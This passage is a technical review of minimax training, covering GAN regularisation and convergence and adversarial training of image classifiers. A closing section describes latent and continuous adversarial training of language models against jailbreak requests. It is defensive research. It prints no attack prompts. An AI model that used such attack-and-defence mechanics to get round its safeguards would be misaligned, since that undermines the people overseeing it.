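R2 is the same penalty evaluated at generated images. For the Dirac-GAN, both penalties equal γy²/2, and subtracting this term makes f strongly concave in y. The penalty pulls the discriminator's slope to zero on the data, so the discriminator doesn't push a correct generator away from the solution. The table gives the long-run change in distance to the solution per simultaneous step of size 0.1, for runs that start close to the solution.

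| γ | Change per step | Path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.12% | spirals outwards |
| 0.2 | −0.88% | spirals inwards |
| 1 | −5% | no rotation |
| 10 | −0.25% | no rotation, but slow |

A very strong penalty slows training because the generator learns only from the discriminator's slope, which the penalty keeps close to zero. The WGAN-GP penalty doesn't stop the cycling because it pushes the slope toward size 1 even when the generator matches the data distribution exactly.

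Mescheder and colleagues prove that, for general GANs, GDA with R1 or R2 converges for small enough learning rates if it starts close enough to a solution. They assume that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation. They list consensus optimisation, which also penalises the length of the objective's gradient, as another locally convergent method. Shugart and Altschuler show that their slingshot steps approximately implement consensus optimisation.

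### Unequal learning rates in 2017

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proved that two-timescale training of a GAN converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve by making a small change to its own weights alone. The proof requires, among other conditions, smooth gradients, bounded weights, learning rates that shrink to zero (the generator's faster), and a discriminator optimum that varies smoothly with the generator. The Dirac-GAN violates the last condition because, for x > 0, a larger y is always better. Mescheder and colleagues found that unequal learning rates do not help there.

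For their experiments, Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID is the distance between two normal distributions, one fitted to the features that a pretrained image classifier computes for real images and the other to the features it computes for generated images. A lower FID is better. They trained each image model eight times per setting, tuned the learning rates for both methods, and reported the best FID.

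| Model and dataset | Equal rates | Unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA faces | 21.4 | 12.5 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 37.7 | 36.9 |
| DCGAN, LSUN bedrooms | 70.4 | 57.5 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 29.3 | 24.8 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN bedrooms | 20.5 | 9.5 |

DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN. On CelebA and LSUN, every DCGAN run with equal rates eventually diverged.

These results are stronger evidence for tuning the two learning rates separately than for the theorem. In the DCGAN runs on CelebA, the generator's rate was 50 times the discriminator's, the reverse of the theorem's ordering. Heusel and colleagues argue that a larger rate does not necessarily disturb the other player more. The WGAN-GP runs follow the theorem's ordering, with a discriminator rate three times the generator's, but they also use one discriminator step per generator step instead of five.

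Their toy example has the same ambiguity. They minimise (1 + x²)(100 − y²) over x and maximise it over y. Near the saddle point (0, 0), the curvature is 200 in x and 2 in y, so a step size of 0.01 for both flips the sign of x at every step without shrinking it. The best pair of rates, 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y, shrinks both variables by 2 per cent per step. Matching each rate to the curvature in its variable is enough to explain this gain.

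### How adversarial generators are trained now

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, built a GAN called R3GAN from three ingredients: R1, R2 and a relativistic loss. The relativistic loss compares each generated image with a real one,

f(x, y) = E[ ℓ( Dᵧ(Gₓ(z)) − Dᵧ(u) ) ].

With the classic loss, a generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake, even if they all look alike, a failure called mode collapse. A loss that pairs real and generated images instead uses each real image as a separate point of comparison.

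Huang and colleagues tested the ingredients on Stacked MNIST, a dataset with 1,000 distinct kinds of image:

| Loss | With R1 only | With R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | diverged | 693 kinds |
| Relativistic | diverged | 1,000 kinds |

Training with the relativistic loss provably converges locally with either penalty alone, but in experiments it diverged with R1 alone, and changing γ from 0.1 to 100 did not help. Early in training, generated images are far from the real ones, so R1, which penalizes the discriminator's gradient at real images, barely limits it at generated ones. Training also failed on this dataset when the penalties were applied only once every eight batches.

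On 256-pixel faces, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a GAN of similar size that uses many specialised tricks. On 64-pixel ImageNet, R3GAN reached 2.09 with one network evaluation, while EDM, a diffusion model that generates an image by removing noise over many steps, reached 2.23 with 79.

R3GAN uses no momentum, and its published settings list one learning rate per dataset, not separate rates for the two players. They also include a moving average of the generator's weights. On the face dataset, this average has a half-life of 500,000 images in a run of 200 million, so it covers only recent and probably similar weights. The default settings do not always work on other datasets. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) reports unstable losses and high FIDs on about 3,600 embryo images, and retunes γ and the early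 phase of training.

Much recent adversarial training starts from a pretrained diffusion model and compresses its many sampling steps into one or a few, as *One-Forcing* (2026) describes for video. The regularisation is usually a variant of R1. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) trains a discriminator with billions of parameters, which is prone to collapse. It avoids the second-order gradients that R1 requires by penalising, at every discriminator step, the squared difference between the discriminator's scores for a real video and a slightly noisy copy. For noise of size σ, this is about σ²‖∇D‖² on average, so the penalty needs a large weight. *SeedVR2* (2025), a one-step video restorer, weights approximate R1 and R2 at 1,000 each, against 1 for the GAN loss. *AgentGarten* (2026) adds R3GAN's relativistic loss to another distillation objective for video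 and computes R1 and R2 exactly, which takes less computation there because most of the discriminator is frozen.

Another approach changes the generator's objective. Many generators can produce the same distribution, and the GAN loss is the same for all of them. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) adds a term that grows with the distance between the noise z and the output G(z), so that the generator that moves the noise least has the lowest loss among them. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) attributes stable training to this term.

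Adversarial training can also work at large scale without other losses. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) turns text-to-image diffusion models into one-step generators using only the non-saturating adversarial loss, with alternating updates. Its critic combines a frozen pretrained network, which processes the images, with trainable attention layers. A naive version collapsed, but the version in *ROAD* uses spectral normalisation, which directly stops any linear layer from stretching its input by a factor above 1. Weight clipping controlled this stretching unevenly.

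The critic outputs many scores per image, and the usual R1 penalty limits only the gradient of their average. If two scores are 10u and −10u, their average is 0, so the penalty vanishes however steep each score is. ROAD instead penalises the gradient of every score. It reaches an FID of 11.03 starting from the diffusion model SDXL and 13.73 from SD3.5-M, better than the multi-step originals.

A competing method avoids the inner maximisation. For some families of scoring functions, a formula gives the largest possible difference in average scores, called the maximum mean discrepancy, so the generator can minimise Φ directly and has no second player to cycle with. In 2017, Arjovsky and colleagues thought this impractical for images, estimating that even 64-pixel ones would need batches of at least 4,096. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) applies the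 idea to features from frozen pretrained networks and finds that the best batch size is above 2,048. Its generator achieved the best one-step results on ImageNet at the time, and scored higher than the previous best on 71.2 per cent of matched samples under an automatic proxy for human preference.

### Does training end near a stationary point?

Game stationarity is not evidence that a generator produces good samples. A discriminator with at least two layers and all its weights at zero has zero slopes, like the two-layer network in the previous section. It also scores every image 0, so the generator's slope is zero too. Any generator paired with this discriminator, even one that outputs static, is therefore at an exactly game-stationary point.

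Conversely, a generator can produce reasonable samples far from any saddle point. In standard GAN runs, Arjovsky and colleagues often found the discriminator's loss close to zero, so f was close to 0 and the discriminator separated real from generated images almost perfectly. Some of these generators still produced meaningful images. If the architecture allows a generator that reproduces the data, that generator would bring f to at most −1.39 against the same discriminator, so the duality gap in such a run is at least about 1.39. The slope of ℓ is nearly zero there, so a test based on small gradients could easily accept the pair.

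ROAD provides more recent evidence from runs that kept the critic's random mixing of image features fixed. The FID first improved, then oscillated and slowly worsened, while the gap between the average scores of real and generated images stayed large and almost constant and the critic's sensitivity to different features stopped changing. When Li and colleagues replaced the mixing with a new random one at six checkpoints, the gap fell from about 5 to about 0, which shows that the critic had adapted to the fixed mixing. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the late deterioration, although each redraw changes the game and moves its stationary points.

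Direct tests of convergence come mostly from small problems. Mescheder and colleagues remark that no metric reliably detects non-convergence in high-dimensional training, so they tested two-dimensional data, where they could estimate the distance to the true distribution. R1 and R2 regularisation did slightly better than WGAN-GP and unregularised training, and produced discriminators that output zero around the data, as the theory predicts. For large models, practitioners can choose a checkpoint by the quality of its samples. Heusel and colleagues stopped training when the FID of the best models no longer fell, and in some of their runs the FID later rose.

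Gradient penalties both damp the rotation and change the objective, so their success does not show whether rotation or worst-case hardness causes the instability.

For sample quality, a low Φ(x) matters more than a stationary pair, since the user keeps only the generator. The Wasserstein critic's loss is useful because it roughly estimates Φ when the critic is trained relatively well before each generator step, as Arjovsky and colleagues do. In their runs, the loss fell as the images improved. The estimate's accuracy depends on the critic, and its scale depends on the critic's architecture, so it cannot be used to rank generators trained against different critics.

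## Adversarial training

In adversarial training, x is the list of a classifier's weights and y is a list of small changes to the training images. For images u₁, …, uₙ with correct labels c₁, …, cₙ, the problem is

minₓ maxᵧ (1/n) Σ ℓ(x; uᵢ + yᵢ, cᵢ).

The loss ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The attacker may change each pixel by at most r, and the result must still be a valid image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the change to a pixel with value p has to lie in the interval

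[max(−r, −p), min(r, 1 − p)].

These intervals form a box. Its sides depend on the fixed images and not on the weights, so the constraint set is a product.

CIFAR-10, the most common test case, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and the usual radius r is 8/255. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so y has about 154 million coordinates. The maximisation still splits into 50,000 separate problems, because each yᵢ appears in only one term of the sum, so training can process the images in batches.

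### One projected sign-gradient step

The standard attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it climbs the loss. Each step is

y′ = P( y + α sign(∇ᵧf) ),

where the sign function replaces every slope with 1, −1 or 0. The table works through one step for four pixels, in units of 1/255, with r = 8 and α = 2.

| Pixel value | Allowed change | Change so far | Slope | After the step | After clipping |
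|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −8 to 8 | 7 | 0.3 | 9 | 8 |
| 250 | −8 to 5 | 4 | 0.002 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | −3 to 8 | −2 | −0.05 | −4 | −3 |
| 100 | −8 to 8 | −1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The bound r stops the first pixel, and the limits of the pixel range stop the second and third. A plain gradient step that moved the first pixel by 2 would have moved the fourth by less than 0.001.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure how well an attack has solved its maximisation problem. They multiply the size of the loss's slope in each pixel by the room left in the uphill direction, then add up the products. This sum is the maximising player's first-order Nash score. In the table it is 0.353 before the step and 0.0007 after it, if the slopes stay the same.

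### Why practice departs from simultaneous GDA

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) set the pattern for most later work. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, its method starts at a random point in the box, takes seven sign-gradient steps of size 2/255, and then updates the weights once. Each weight update therefore requires eight gradient computations, compared with one for simultaneous GDA.

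The several ascent steps are meant to bring y close to a best reply. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of f in x at a best reply is the gradient of the worst case Φ. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that this gradient can be useless at a poor reply. The pair (0, 0) on (x − y)² is an example.

The tracking-error argument for two-timescale GDA relies on y carrying over from one step to the next. In adversarial training, each image comes up once per pass through the data. With batches of 128, about 390 weight updates separate two visits, so a stored perturbation may be out of date. Starting from a new perturbation at each visit avoids this, provided that a few steps are enough to find a strong attack from any start. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images. They found many maxima, far apart but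 with nearly the same loss, and note that isolated higher maxima could still exist.

Mądry and colleagues use sign steps because they make the step size easier to choose. Sign steps also suit the box, because among all changes of at most α per pixel, the sign step raises the loss most to first order. However, sign steps have a fixed length, so a pixel whose best value lies inside its interval keeps jumping back and forth across that value. The sign function is also discontinuous, so Brouwer's theorem no longer guarantees that the update has a fixed point.

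Simultaneous updates can also work. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) compute the gradients with respect to the weights and the perturbation in a single backward pass, then update both. They train on each batch m times in a row and divide the number of passes through the data by m. The perturbation carries over to the next batch, even though that batch has different images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

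| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Simultaneous, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.4% | 816 |
| Simultaneous, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |

With eight repeats, training with simultaneous sign steps matches the robustness of PGD training in about a seventh of the time. With two, the attacker takes too few steps to find a strong perturbation. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020) argues that simultaneous updates can also produce models that do better on new data.

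### Which convergence results apply

Wang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for this kind of training. They assume that the loss is smooth, that gradient noise has variance at most σ², and that the loss is strongly concave in y, with constant μ, inside each box. If every attack reaches a score of at most δ, the average squared slope of Φ over T weight updates is at most

4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L²δ/μ,

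where Δ is how far Φ starts above its minimum. (They use separate smoothness constants for weights and images, which are merged here.) More training shrinks the first term but not the second. With L = 1, μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.2, so the guarantee never brings the slope below about 0.45. The reason is that strong concavity places y within √(δ/μ) of the best reply, and smoothness turns this distance into an error of up to L√(δ/μ) in the slope that the weights follow.

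The concavity assumption fails for every classifier built from linear layers and ReLU units. Such a network is linear on each of many small regions of image space, and the cross-entropy is convex in the network's outputs, so on each region the loss is convex in the image and cannot be strongly concave. Mądry and colleagues also found in experiments that the loss dips in the middle of the line between two maxima. Adversarial training of deep networks is thus a nonconvex-nonconcave problem, and no general theorem guarantees that it converges quickly.

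Solving the maximisation exactly does not guarantee convergence either. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) analyses a simple game in which a linear classifier and an attacker take turns playing best responses. The classifier may never converge, even though the game has an equilibrium with a robust classifier. Taking one small weight step per attack, as practitioners do, is safer.

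For linear classifiers, the maximisation has a closed-form solution. Let w be the weights and s the label, either 1 or −1. The attacker's best move shifts every pixel by r against the sign of s times its weight, which lowers the margin s·(w·u) by r times the sum of the absolute weights. With w = (2, −1), u = (0.5, 0.25), s = 1 and r = 0.25, the margin falls from 0.75 to 0. One sign step of size r from the clean input finds this worst case exactly, so training becomes ordinary minimisation of a convex function.

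*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies gradient descent on this problem with the logistic loss, on data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. With any constant step size, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin. The loss falls at a rate of order 1/t, up to logarithmic factors, but the constant depends on the data. For every radius and every number of steps T, there is a dataset on which the loss is still a fixed amount above its minimum after T steps. So even with a perfect attacker and a convex objective, adversarial training can be much slower than ordinary training, which can reach order 1/T² with large steps.

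### Catastrophic overfitting

The attack that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single sign step of size r from the clean image. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against it at large radii had no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made single-step training work by starting from a random point in the box, and called the failure catastrophic overfitting. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with step sizes in units of 1/255. The third column is calculated from the update rule, ignoring the pixel range.

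| Start | Step size | Average size of change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | 8 | 6 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10 | 6.9 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16 | 8 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Training collapsed in the two cases where every pixel moved the full distance. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers an explanation consistent with this. Random starts shorten the perturbation, and the loss is closer to linear over shorter distances, as the single-step method assumes. Random starts help less at larger radii. At r = 16/255, they gave 22.2% accuracy under PGD, against 30.7% for ten-step training.

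Single-step training minimises the loss at the perturbation found by one ascent step, which is only a lower bound on Φ. Training can lower this bound by moving to weights for which the single step fails to find a worst-case perturbation.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked such a collapse. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the data). In a rerun with frequent checkpoints, the drop took 75 batches. During the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the training attack's direction became unrelated to PGD's. Pan also kept a moving average of the weights, which stayed robust. On the straight line from this average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5% while robustness fell by 69 to 77%. The training loss therefore gives gradient descent almost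 no push back toward the robust weights.

To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their average when robustness on held-out images drops. Combined with extra loss terms that keep the outputs on clean and attacked images close, the reset prevented collapse in every run, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs without resets collapsed. However, the reset fails for plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan measured the drift, because there the average eventually drifts too.

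*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, in which the network learns to treat the perturbation as a trigger that reveals the label. In a study discussed below, an FGSM-trained network classified 94% of FGSM-attacked images correctly but only 75% of clean ones, which supports this explanation. It is compatible with the earlier explanation, which concerns why training doesn't undo what the network learns.

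### Robust accuracy then and now

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained with r = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01, and reached 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack.

Researchers now usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used by the RobustBench leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for r = 8/255. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., AAAI 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 44.07% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100.

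Much of the gain in robust accuracy since 2017 comes from more data and computation. In one study, the best CIFAR-10 model trained for 10,000 epochs on a mixture that included images from a diffusion model. In a smaller test, accuracy under a 40-step attack was 56.9% when the model trained on the original images alone and 73.8% when 90% of the training images were generated.

Single-step training remains far behind these models, but it uses smaller networks and no extra data. Pan reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is 0.25 points above a multi-step reference and took about half the computing time. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.62% on CIFAR-10 with a modified step. The same training setup with an ordinary FGSM step collapsed in one of three runs.

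*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. In its small human study, about a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their original labels, so part of the remaining error may be impossible to remove.

### Do the two players share one objective?

Benchmarks measure classification errors, but adversarial training uses the cross-entropy loss. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution is sound for the classifier, which can safely minimise an upper bound on its errors, but not for the attacker, because maximising an upper bound may not cause any errors.

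Their example compares two attacked images in a problem with ten classes. One perturbation gives the correct class probability 0.11, one wrong class 0.09, and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. A second perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first perturbation and fails to change the prediction.

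Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the score of a wrong class minus that of the correct class. The attacker does this once for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference, which is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the perturbed input. The classifier still minimises the cross-entropy at that perturbation, so the two objectives are no longer opposites and the saddle-point theory no longer applies directly.

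The standard objective does carry a guarantee if the attacker finds the true maximum. When the model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Any attack can therefore break at most a fraction Φ/ln 2 of the training images, which is about 29% if Φ is 0.2. If Φ is above ln 2, as in the example above, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee.

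However, a near-minimal Φ does not guarantee a near-minimal error rate. Suppose that two labels are equally likely for every input. A constant prediction is then wrong half the time, whatever the attacker does. If a classifier's score instead alternates between a small positive and a small negative value over distances shorter than r, the attacker can always reach the wrong sign, so the error is 100%. Yet the worst-case loss approaches its minimum, ln 2, as the scores shrink. For two-class problems, *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) identifies which losses avoid such failures, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) bounds the excess error in terms of the excess loss.

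The experiments of Robey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch matters more for testing than for training. As an attack, their method came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading models, with fewer steps. As a training method, it did no better than PGD training when both used their best checkpoint, with 44.3% accuracy against 44.4% under a strong adaptive attack. At the end of training, their method had 44.1% and PGD training had 42.6%, because PGD training suffered from robust overfitting, a gradual loss of robustness on test images late in training. Early stopping recovers most of the benefit without changing the attacker's objective.

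### Language models

Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot change a prompt by a small amount the way PGD changes a pixel. Continuous adversarial training avoids this problem by perturbing the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of later layers as well.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical set-up. Each harmful request has a harmful and a harmless answer, and the objective is the loss on the harmless answer minus the loss on the harmful one. The attacker raises this objective with 16 projected steps on the embeddings and the activations of three layers, and training then updates a small set of added weights to lower it. Each perturbation must have length below 6, so the allowed set is a ball, not a box. As written, the objective is also unbounded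 below, because the model can make the harmful answer ever less likely. Convergence theorems that assume a finite Δ therefore don't cover it.

Users attack LLMs with tokens, so robustness to embedding changes is useful only if it carries over to prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves a bound on the error under prompt attacks for simplified linear transformers that are trained on perturbed embeddings and learn regression tasks from examples in the prompt. The bound decreases as the training perturbations grow. It also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, so Fu and Wang add a penalty on these values when training real models.

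Other work changes the maximising player:

- Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, also let the attacker shift weight towards the hardest training examples, within limits. The objective is linear in these weights, so this part of the attacker's problem is concave.
- *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) saves computation by attacking a reduced copy of the model that keeps only its most important neurons. The two players then follow slopes of different functions, so this game isn't exactly zero-sum either.

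### What a game-stationary pair would certify

If a linear classifier has a nonzero weight on every pixel, the slope of the loss in each coordinate of the perturbation y never changes sign. The worst-case perturbation is therefore the only stationary one, so every game-stationary pair contains it.

For a deep network, a stationary perturbation can be far from the worst one. If the output for the correct class exceeds every other output by 20, the slope of the cross-entropy is around a billionth of its usual size, so almost any perturbation counts as approximately stationary. This kind of flatness can be misleading. Pan's collapsed networks appeared to have 86% accuracy under a three-step attack, but a ten-step attack broke them.

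Stationarity also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could learn to predict the same class for every input. No perturbation can change such a network's prediction, so it is perfectly robust, but it misclassifies every input from the other classes.

Even an exact saddle point would be optimal only for the training images and the chosen radius and loss. The robust accuracy of Robey and colleagues' PGD-trained network on test images fell from 46.7% at its best checkpoint to 39.9% at the end of training. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes this to the weights gaining an advantage over the attacker when the learning rate drops, after which the network memorises features that don't carry over to new images. A saddle point may not exist for a single fixed classifier, but *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples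 Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when both the classifier and the attacker can randomise.

Certifying robustness on an image requires an upper bound on the maximum loss over its box, but any attack gives only a lower bound. Certified defences compute these upper bounds, but Wong and colleagues noted in 2020 that such defences guaranteed less robustness than adversarial training achieved in tests.
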